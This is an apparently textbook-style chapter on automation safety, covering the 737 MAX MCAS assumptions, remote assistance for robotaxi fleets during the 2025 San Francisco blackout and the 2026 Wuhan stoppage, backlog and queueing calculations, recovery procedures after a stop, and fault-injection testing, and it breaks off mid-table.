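The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviews how Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS movement. In a simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the tail as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate the failed sensor, so the column did not shake and the pilots received no alerts about conflicting airspeed or altitude readings.

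Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and correct it at once. It classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB concluded that these assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of many simultaneous alerts. The pilots on all three flights behaved differently from Boeing's assumptions and from one another. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

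The cutout switches worked, and one of three crews used them to save the aircraft. Nobody had tested whether pilots would choose those switches in time while the same fault gave them several other problems to solve. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could set off, and to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also recommended displays that show which action matters most. The NTSB saw a resemblance to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognise that ice had blocked the speed sensors.

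### Bainbridge's argument and the replies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer automates a task because people are unreliable, then leaves them the parts that were too hard to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. But people lose manual skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may be out of practice. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than usual.

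Bainbridge also argued that someone who suddenly takes over a process must first work out its current state, which an operator controlling it continuously would already know. People are also bad at watching for rare events, and their attention declines within about half an hour. They practise less often as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

The NTSB's review, which notes that pilots get far fewer chances to practise emergency skills than normal ones, supports part of this. The takeover experiments also fit, since one rehearsal made participants one second faster. But their second takeover came in the same session or the next, so the experiments provide little evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

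Some carmakers respond by monitoring the driver. A camera can detect closed eyes or a phone in the hand, each of which delayed drivers by more than a second in the experiments, and the car can then sound an alarm or slow down. This deals with inattention but not with lost skill or a wrong diagnosis, so it would not have helped the 737 MAX pilots, who were awake and flying by hand.

Another response is a longer warning. This works well when the car can predict that it will leave its operating envelope, for example at a motorway exit, but less well for surprises. At 95 km/h a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds, more than twice the 120-metre view of the robotaxi in the table of reduced envelopes. And if a sensor fails, the car must drive safely without it for the ten seconds of the warning. A car that can do that could use the time to brake gently to a standstill by itself.

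The third reply is to design the machine so that its safety never depends on a person taking over, as SAE International requires at Level 4. People nearby keep the stop button, which is much easier to use than taking over. This is the most convincing reply for machines that have a safe place to stop. It doesn't entirely remove Bainbridge's problem, because someone still has to drive the broken machine away or help it remotely, and those people also get little practice.

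A designer who must rely on takeovers, as in an airliner, can at least treat the person as a component with a measured failure rate. In the earlier example, the enlarged fleet had 400 failures a year. If each required a takeover and one person in a hundred responded too late, four failures a year would go uncontrolled, plus those in which someone responded in time but did the wrong thing.

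## Remote help for a fleet

A robotaxi that stops on an empty street at night has nobody aboard to take the wheel and often nobody nearby to press a button. Help has to come over a mobile network from an office that also serves hundreds or thousands of other cars. Remote help can work well on an ordinary day but fail badly when many cars need it at once.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Besides remote assistance and remote driving, staff can simply monitor a vehicle, and each job makes different demands on the link.

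| Job | What the person does | What the link must provide | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Watches status reports and alarms | Short messages; a delay of several seconds is harmless | Staff lose track of the car, which can carry on |
| Remote assistance | Answers the car's question or suggests a path | Camera images and short replies; a delay of a second is usually tolerable | The car has to resolve the question alone |
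| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Continuous video and commands, with very little delay and no gaps | The car has to stop by itself at once |

Delay is most dangerous in remote driving. The driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each command takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres before it can respond, even if the driver reacts instantly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

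In remote assistance, the agent's thinking time usually matters more than the link's delay. If an agent takes ten seconds to answer, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves 50 metres in that time. The car therefore has to check the advice against its own sensors when it acts.

### What the companies told the Senate

Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that staff can only advise Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora designed the trucks so that nobody, including an attacker, can steer or brake them remotely.

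Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in six US cities and, according to its letter, about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. Agents answer within seconds on average, and the car resolves most questions itself before they reply. Only US staff handle collisions and calls with the police.

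Markey's office criticised the longer delay for overseas agents. The extra fifth of a second per round trip would be a serious problem for remote driving, but in remote assistance it is short compared with the time an agent needs to understand the scene. The office also complained that overseas agents need no US driving licence, which is a separate issue.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Its staff in Texas and California normally give advice or send simple commands, such as a short move forwards or backwards. If those fail, they can take control of a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a total delay of 300 milliseconds. Waymo has a more limited tool that prompts a stopped car to move on to the shoulder at 2 mph,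 but it had never used the tool outside training.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles request remote help. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether one agent for 43 cars is enough. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. That suggests its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show how many remote interactions there are in total.

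### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car correctly stopped. It then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

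All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. A car can reject an agent's suggested path through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. In the bus incident, however, the car asked for help because its software was uncertain, so it had no reliable basis for rejecting the agent's answer. Markey's office wondered whether a slow link or the lack of a US licence was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, which makes both less likely, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

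The car could send the question to a second agent before it acts on an answer that would take it past a possible school bus. But both agents would be looking at the same video, so they could make the same mistake, as can happen when a monitor shares a sensor with the main controller. Every double check also takes up two agents, which matters when staff are short.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in confirmation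 requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the agents' answers.

Cars waiting for an answer stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, some with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his apartment. There were more than 1,500 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe these as 1,500 cars, but Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so some cars may have stopped more than once.

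A dispatcher at the city's 911 centre called Waymo's line for first responders and spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

The city and the company have given different accounts of the damage:

| | City's account | Waymo's account |
|---|---|---|
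| Cars that people had to retrieve | At least 63, including at least two that first responders moved | 62 by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, plus two by first responders |
| Effect on emergency services | At least three cars got in the way, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires | A "small number of instances" of obstruction |
| How long cars blocked traffic | Asked Waymo for the figures in March 2026 | Declined to disclose them |

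The two retrieval counts nearly agree. Both accounts of the obstruction may be true, since a single car in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance. One of the fires the blocked firefighters were trying to reach was the substation fire itself. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that a Waymo representative, citing trade secrets, also refused to give state regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline.

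### How the backlog grows

The rates in this calculation are illustrative, since Waymo has not published its own. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, together they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour on an ordinary day, that makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 agents busy.

Then the traffic lights fail, and 1,500 cars each request help once every five minutes. That makes 300 requests a minute, not counting cars in other cities, and the backlog grows by 160 a minute.

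The backlog grows more slowly as it gets longer, because waiting cars send no new requests. After five minutes about 500 cars are waiting, and after ten minutes about 690. The backlog levels off at 800 cars, when the 700 still moving send requests as fast as the agents can clear them. From then on, a typical car waits nearly six minutes for an answer, drives for five minutes, and sends another request.

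Planners can't easily predict the demand for remote help during a blackout from ordinary demand. If requests are independent and average 50 a minute, they will almost never exceed 90 by chance, so a capacity of 140 seems ample. But a blackout is a common-cause failure, in which every car faces the same question at once, so the requests are no longer independent.

### Keeping the queue short

The obvious remedy, adding agents, is expensive. In the example, 300 requests a minute would keep 150 agents constantly busy. Requests arrive unevenly, so a common rule of thumb adds about the square root of 150, or 12, for a total of 162. Covering a rare blackout would therefore mean paying 92 extra agents on every shift. A company could train other employees to step in, but 500 cars would be waiting within five minutes, so those employees would have to be very close by. A fleet-wide drill would show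 whether they could start in time.

The company can also limit the fleet to what its agents can support. Seventy agents could keep up with 700 cars that each request help every five minutes. The fleet size in an operating envelope should therefore depend on the worst shared event the company means to handle, as well as on demand for rides. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, adds staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available.

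Reducing the number of requests may be cheaper. If each of the 1,500 cars asked for help no more than once every 11 minutes, the original 70 agents could keep up. Cars can act alone where tests have shown this to be safe. An agent could also answer once for every car approaching the same dark signal. If five cars shared each answer, 300 requests a minute would fall to 60, but a wrong answer would affect all five cars.

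Each request also needs a time limit and a safe default for when nobody answers. Designers have to choose a default for each question, as they choose a safe state for each failure. A car that has waited 20 seconds at a dark signal could treat it as a four-way stop if its view is clear. Otherwise, it could turn off the road and park. A car facing a possible school bus should stay where it is. When the time runs out, the car should cancel the request so that agents don't waste time on questions that no longer matter.

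The default behavior has to work without a connection to remote staff, because a power cut can also disable the mobile network. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over. Motional's cars also move to a safe position and stop when they lose the connection. That is reasonable for one car in a radio dead spot, but if the network failed across a city, the whole fleet would be looking for places to stop at the same time.

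Agents also need to take the most urgent requests first. In a first-come, first-served queue, a car blocking an ambulance would wait nearly six minutes, like any other car. But with 70 agents working, one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds, so a request moved to the front would reach an agent almost at once. Ranking requests by urgency shortens the most harmful waits without changing the average wait.

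Ranking is harder when cars block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed this happening during the blackout, so agents may have had to free some cars before others could move. That is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. Smith also warned that a badly managed queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would alone. He was speculating about Waymo, but he said he had seen the problem elsewhere in the industry.

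### The critics and Waymo's reply

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The queueing example supports him. If half the 1,500 cars had parked at the start, the other 750 would have sent 150 requests a minute, only slightly more than the agents could clear.

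Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures. In a report carried by Cyprus Mail, she and Koopman said companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman also argued that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can cope with an earthquake.

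Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. An update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its emergency-line staff more training and created a system for ranking problems. It would not say how many people it had added.

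The update deals with the main cause of the backlog, but it also removes a check. Waymo stressed that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. With that record, the true rate could still be as high as one incident in about 2,300 crossings, at 95 percent confidence. Some of those cars had also probably waited for an agent's approval, so the record is weaker evidence about cars that cross without it.

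City supervisors also questioned Waymo's reliance on staff in the Philippines. A Waymo manager answered that their location had made no difference during the blackout. Tesla took the opposite view in a filing with a California regulator, arguing that American staff know local road rules better, have better connections and are less exposed to cyberattacks (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). Those may be good reasons to prefer American staff, but they don't explain the backlog. An extra 0.2 seconds on a 30-second request reduces capacity by less than 1 percent.

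### California's 30-second rule

California had already passed a law on part of this problem. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) summarises the law, which covers cars operating without a person in the driver's seat. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to run a dedicated phone line for emergency services and fit each car with a two-way voice link. A first responder must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the operator must know the car's situation and be able to disable the car, move it as the responder directs or let the responder move it.

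California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Local emergency officials can now close a zone to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of being notified. In March, Waymo had been unable to commit to connecting its software to San Francisco's similar warnings. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised.

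Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Officers could previously cite only a human driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

To meet the 30-second limit in a major emergency, a company needs staff who do not also answer calls from the cars. If responders make two calls a minute and each call lasts five minutes, ten people will be on the phone at any given time. The limit covers only the wait for a person, so an operator could pick up in ten seconds and still need half an hour to get the car out of the way.

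Before the rule took effect, officials from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators that reaching Waymo could take up to three minutes, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. No public measurements seem to exist of how quickly companies have answered since July. The available evidence concerns blocked roads, and it is discouraging. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reported that Waymo's cars worsened traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July, three days after the rule began, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie raised the matter with the state. A week later, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that first responders were still complaining of blocked routes and delays.

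On 8 July the federal road-safety regulator told operators across the country to keep their vehicles from interfering with first responders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). San Diego's council asked for more local control in September. Waymo called the request premature and said it had already trained nearly 300 of the city's first responders.

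None of this proves that companies are breaking the 30-second rule, since a car can block a street while its operator answers every call promptly. Better data on stoppages would help, but Waymo has redacted how long they last from the reports that companies must file with the state's utilities commission, according to Hatlestad (2026) in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and opposes the robotaxi expansion, but the complaint is consistent with Waymo's refusal to give San Francisco the same information.

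State senator Dave Cortese proposed further controls in a bill, SB 1246. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported in the spring that the bill then included a limit on how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor. In the queueing example, covering the blackout would require a limit of about nine cars per agent, which would leave most agents idle on an ordinary day. Setting a maximum waiting time during a surge instead would let companies choose between hiring more agents and building cars that need less help.

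California has since approved fines for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fines would apply to a delay like the 40 minutes the ambulance lost in the blackout, but not to a 25-minute delay.

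## Recovery and return to service

A robotaxi company must move a stopped car out of an ambulance's way within half an hour to avoid California's new fines. That leaves little time to find out why the car stopped, and staff under pressure to clear the road may restart a car that is still faulty.

### From the safe state to full service

Suppose the delivery robot whose lidar failed on the crossing has used its cameras to reach the far pavement and has stopped there. Its operator could return it to service in seven steps.

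1. Staff confirm that the robot really is in its safe state, with its brakes on and its motors off. A robot that is only waiting for data might set off again when the data returns.
2. They protect people nearby, for example by switching on its lights and sending someone sooner if it blocks a wheelchair ramp.
3. They work out what failed. They save the robot's logs first, since a reboot can erase them.
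4. A technician clears the fault and tests the repair.
5. Someone with the authority to do so approves the restart.
6. The robot resumes work in a reduced envelope, perhaps on pavements only.
7. It gets its full envelope back after an agreed number of hours without trouble.

The order of the recovery steps can change. If the robot had stopped in the traffic lane, someone would need to push it to the pavement before anyone read the logs.

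The third step often ends without an answer. Suppose 100 robots have each lost their lidar once. A loose connector caused 50 of the failures, and a software bug that an update has since fixed caused the other 50. A loose connector works until something shakes it, so a bench test catches only 15 of the 50, or 30 percent. Of the 85 robots that pass the test, 35 still have a loose connector.

The reduced envelope helps to find those 35. If a loose connector drops out once every 20 hours on average, only about three of the 35 will get through 50 hours of pavement duty without a dropout. The other 32 or so will fail again on a pavement instead of a crossing.

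### Why a reset must not restart the machine

A factory worker presses the emergency stop and climbs in beside a robot arm to free a jammed part. A colleague notices the pressed button, assumes someone forgot to reset it, and twists it to release it. If releasing the button restarted the robot, the arm would move while the first worker was still beside it.

The reset only makes a restart possible. A second, deliberate command starts the machine, and the person who gives it should be able to see the whole danger area. Likewise, nothing should start moving when power returns after a cut.

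Even a separate start button is not enough if the person pressing it can't see everyone. In factories, each worker who enters the danger area hangs a personal padlock on the power switch, and nobody can restore power until every worker has removed their own. The two operators who walked up to halted mine trucks in Western Australia had no such lock, and the trucks moved off. A robotaxi could have an equivalent, such as a switch beside the door that prevents the remote office from moving the car until the person at the roadside releases the switch.

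The right person to authorise a restart depends on why the machine stopped. One reasonable division is this:

| Reason for the stop | Who releases the machine | What they must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pressed the emergency stop | A person who can see the danger area | Why it was pressed, and that everyone is clear |
| A part failed | A technician | The repair has passed a test |
| A collision | A safety manager who is not responsible for that day's service | Nobody is under or against the machine, and the data is safe |
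| Many machines failed together | The company's head of safety, and in some places a regulator | The shared cause, and that the fix works on a few machines |

An autonomous car can on its own lift a speed cap imposed because of glare, but once it has begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person needs to release it.

### Robots that recover by themselves

Sending a person to every fallen or stuck robot is expensive, so researchers also train robots to recover alone. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up after a fall. They trained it in simulation in two stages. The software first searched for any movement that got the robot to its feet, however violent. It then learned a slower, smoother version that the real motors could follow, from varied starting postures and on varied ground. On real surfaces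 including concrete, grass and snow, the robot got up in 78 percent of attempts, compared with 42 percent for the manufacturer's controller.

Attempts to get up after a fall are rarely independent. If they were, a robot that succeeds on 78 percent of tries would get up within two tries 95 percent of the time. Suppose instead that it always gets up on firm ground, gets up 56 percent of the time on slippery ground, and falls equally often on each. The average is still 78 percent, but every failure happens on slippery ground, where the second try has the same poor odds as the first. The robot then gets up within two tries after 90 percent of falls, and the rest still need a person.

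A robot getting up can also hurt someone who has bent down to help it. In a public place, it should stay down until its sensors, or a remote agent, confirm that nobody is within reach.

A similar choice arises when a robot arm fails to grasp an object. A second try often works if the arm first backs away and takes a new picture, since the object has usually moved. Repeating the same motion from the old picture mostly fails again, and each miss may push the object closer to the edge of the shelf.

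A rough rule is to retry only if

p × H > b × D

where p is the chance that the retry works, H the cost of calling a person, b the chance that the retry breaks something and D the cost of the damage. If help costs $1, a smashed jar costs $20, and a retry has a 60 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of breaking the jar, the retry saves 60 cents on average and loses a dollar. The arm should call for help. With a towel in place of the jar, it could keep trying for as long as anyone cared to wait.

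Retries can do harm across a fleet too. If a server fails and 400 cars try to reconnect every second, the requests may overload it as soon as it comes back. To prevent this, programmers usually make each machine wait a random time that grows after every failed attempt.

### How many machines are waiting

The number of machines that need a person at any moment follows from Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory:

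L = λ × W

The average number of stranded machines, L, equals the rate at which machines become stranded, λ, multiplied by the average time until someone has retrieved them, W. In an illustrative fleet of 3,000 where each machine stops once every 500 hours, six machines stop every hour. If a retrieval takes half an hour, including the crew's journey, an average of three machines are stranded at any time. A manager might conclude from that figure that a handful of crews is plenty.

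If 60 machines stop at once and the crews can clear six an hour, the last machine waits ten hours, assuming no others stop. But the other 2,940 machines would normally produce almost six new stops an hour, so unless the company parks them, the crews will barely reduce the backlog. This adds to the case for suspending service early, as Philip Koopman argued Waymo should have done in the San Francisco blackout.

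Doubling the crews would cut the ten hours to five. If remote staff could get 45 of the 60 machines moving again, the original crews would need only two and a half hours for the remaining 15. Remote release therefore saves a lot of time, provided it still works in the kind of failure that stranded the machines. Crews may also be slower than usual because the stranded machines are blocking their routes.

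### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). A traffic officer quoted by The Standard put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Apollo Go had about 400 cars in the city, according to 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), so roughly a quarter of the local fleet stopped.

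Some of the cars were stopped in fast lanes or on elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions. Police said nobody was injured.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that the app kept showing the trip as active and that nobody answered his customer service calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

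HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* has a similar account from a Mr Lu, apparently the same man. He could not get through on the SOS button while the car was stopped in the road. At around 10 pm the car drove itself to the shoulder, and about an hour later police and an Apollo Go driver reached him.

One of the other passengers saw an on-screen message promising staff within five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Nobody came, but the SOS button did connect, and the passenger got out unaided. Another pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

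Since the button worked for some people, an overloaded call centre may explain more than broken hardware does. If ten agents had each taken five minutes per call, the last of 100 callers would have waited 45 minutes. Apollo Go may have been able to keep its promise of help in five minutes for one broken-down car, but for 100 it would have needed crews standing by all over the city. Police and company staff went from car to car and had everyone out by the early hours of 1 April.

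#### The cause

The only official finding is a preliminary one. Wuhan's police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said that the investigation was continuing.

Press accounts of the cause conflict. In July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated, without naming a source, that the cars had lost their link to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal risk manoeuvre that stopped them where they were. Soon after the event, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had given Wang his opinion that a broken link was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The recorded message about the network is only weak evidence for a broken link, since a company may play such a message whatever has gone wrong.

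NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, gives a very different explanation. It reports that investigators had preliminarily concluded that Baidu engineers, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop on the spot so that they could collect data. A final report was due by the end of May.

No such report seems to have appeared. Bloomberg's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), published in The Straits Times, reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details as of late July. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings, but on 5 September FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not explained the cause or the repairs.

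The two explanations call for different repairs. A car that stops in its lane when it loses the link needs a better default, such as driving to the shoulder using its own sensors. If engineers sent the stop command, the link was working, and the company needs to limit what a command can do. It could send every fleet-wide command to five parked cars first, and program the cars to reject a routine stop command in a live lane.

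Mr Lu's car is the best public evidence on either point, though one car proves little about the other 99. It drove itself to the shoulder after a long wait, so it was physically able to leave the lane at least by then. This suggests that it had been waiting for a connection or for permission, and that it could have reached a better safe state than a stop in lane.

#### The permit freeze and the restart

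Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. That month central government bodies summoned the industry and told local governments to check their own trials, and China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. According to 星岛头条, which cites Bloomberg, the freeze kept companies from adding cars, starting new trials or moving into new cities. Existing services elsewhere continued, and rivals such as Pony.ai kept operating.

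The national review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. By October Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

Apollo Go resumed service in stages. By late June it was running normally in Shenzhen, Chongqing and some other cities, with new safety cards in the cars to help passengers find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. In Wuhan most of the fleet was still parked under covers. Residents saw cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. Since the start of August, people have been able to order rides in three districts: the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang.

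FintecDaily describes these areas as mainly suburban and outside the crowded centre, and reports that some users in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. The service covered 3,000 square kilometres before the stoppage.

This resembles the sixth step of the recovery procedure, a restart in a reduced envelope. Outsiders can't tell how well Apollo Go completed the earlier steps, because the company has published neither a diagnosis nor a description of the repair. They also don't know what the company must demonstrate before it returns to the city centre. On 18 August Apollo Go updated its risk notice for passengers, which now lists network failures and lost communications among the risks they accept when they order a ride.

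#### The mandatory standard

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, due to take effect in July 2027, addresses lost links. The industry ministry had published a first draft in February, so the standard is not purely a response to Wuhan. According to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), the June version allowed remote assistance but specified that the automated driving system should not depend on it to drive. If the link becomes unstable or remote help fails, the car has to cope with its own equipment, for instance by making a safe stop.

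The ministry announced the consultation a week before the 24 June deadline for public comments, according to Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026). The national standards authorities approved the text on 30 July, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final version.

Sun Hang, one of the drafters, told 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 4 car should come to rest in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic, and that a Level 3 car should aim for the roadside. This is more demanding than stopping without help, which a car can do even in the middle lane of a ring road. If a car can still drive when its link fails, stopping in lane would miss that aim.

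The lost-link rule would help less with the other reported cause, because cars that obey a stop command still have their link. Manufacturers will also have to document how their systems handle faults and show that those systems work in abnormal conditions. For a lost link, a test team can show this on a closed track by cutting the connection while the car is in the middle lane and recording where it stops.

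## Testing with faults present

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see what follows. A small test might cut a car's connection on a test track and record where the car stops. In a full campaign, engineers take the faults from the hazard analysis and cause each one in simulation, then on real hardware, then on a closed site and finally in supervised service. They compare the results with limits they wrote down beforehand.

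### Choosing the faults

A hazard analysis can list thousands of failures, so testers group those that look alike to the rest of the machine.

| Fault | How a tester can cause it | Why a monitor may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor | Unplug it | It rarely does, because the data stop |
| Frozen sensor | Keep sending the last image | Data still arrive and look normal |
| Noisy sensor | Add random errors, or spray the lens | Each reading may be within its limits |
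| Plausibly wrong sensor | Turn a camera slightly; report a false height | A healthy sensor could give the same value |
| Weak actuator | Limit brake pressure; lock a joint | It shows only when the machine needs full force |
| Slow computer | Run a heavy program alongside | The results are correct but out of date |
| Late or missing messages | Delay or delete some of them | Short gaps are normal |
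| Failed infrastructure | Switch off a traffic signal | All the machine's own parts are healthy |
| Absent or overloaded staff | Leave its requests unanswered | A slow answer looks like no answer |

Unplugging a camera is the easiest of these tests to run and one of the least informative. A camera knocked two degrees out of line still sends sharp images, but a pedestrian 50 metres ahead appears almost two metres to one side of their true position.

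Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. Their free toolkit can add 94 kinds of fault (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) to recorded data, at four levels of severity. It labels every faulty frame, so a team can check exactly when its monitor should have reacted. Sorting by origin helps reveal gaps in a test plan. Possenti and colleagues found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and leave out loose mounts and faulty sensor software.

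### From simulation to supervised service

Simulation comes first because it is cheap and cannot hurt anyone. Testers can simulate a brake failure at every point on a route overnight. But a simulation that runs entirely on office computers may not reproduce delays that occur on the car's own processor.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports results from a hardware bench, where a real onboard computer drives a simulated car. The bench sends this small computer camera images of a simulated road ten times a second. The testers delayed some images for so long that the driving software discarded them, then counted how often the software completed each manoeuvre.

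| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp bend | 100% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

A failed manoeuvre is not necessarily a crash, but a designer could use figures like these to define a reduced operating envelope. For example, a car that loses 5 percent of its images might still follow traffic but should not overtake.

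The bench can also flip single bits inside the processor, as a hardware fault might. Flips did the most damage in the software that controls steering and speed, and the least in the software that interprets images. This may be partly because a new image soon replaces a misread one, while a wrong steering command moves the car at once.

The closed site adds real motors, weather and radio links. Amazon describes two fault tests for its MK30, a delivery drone with six propellers. In one, software stops a motor in flight to check that the drone can return to its launch site. In the other, the software disables the main flight computer to check that the backup takes over. Amazon repeats both tests right after launch, at the moment of delivery, and in vertical and horizontal flight.

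In supervised service, a safety driver sits in the car and the team injects only faults that the car has already handled on the closed site. For example, the software might ignore one camera for ten seconds on a quiet street, and the driver would have a switch to restore it. The team should test faults that the driver could not correct, such as a loss of braking, only on the closed site.

### Limits set in advance

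Each test should produce five measurements. This hypothetical run, on a closed track, freezes the forward lidar of a robotaxi at 50 km/h.

| Measurement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
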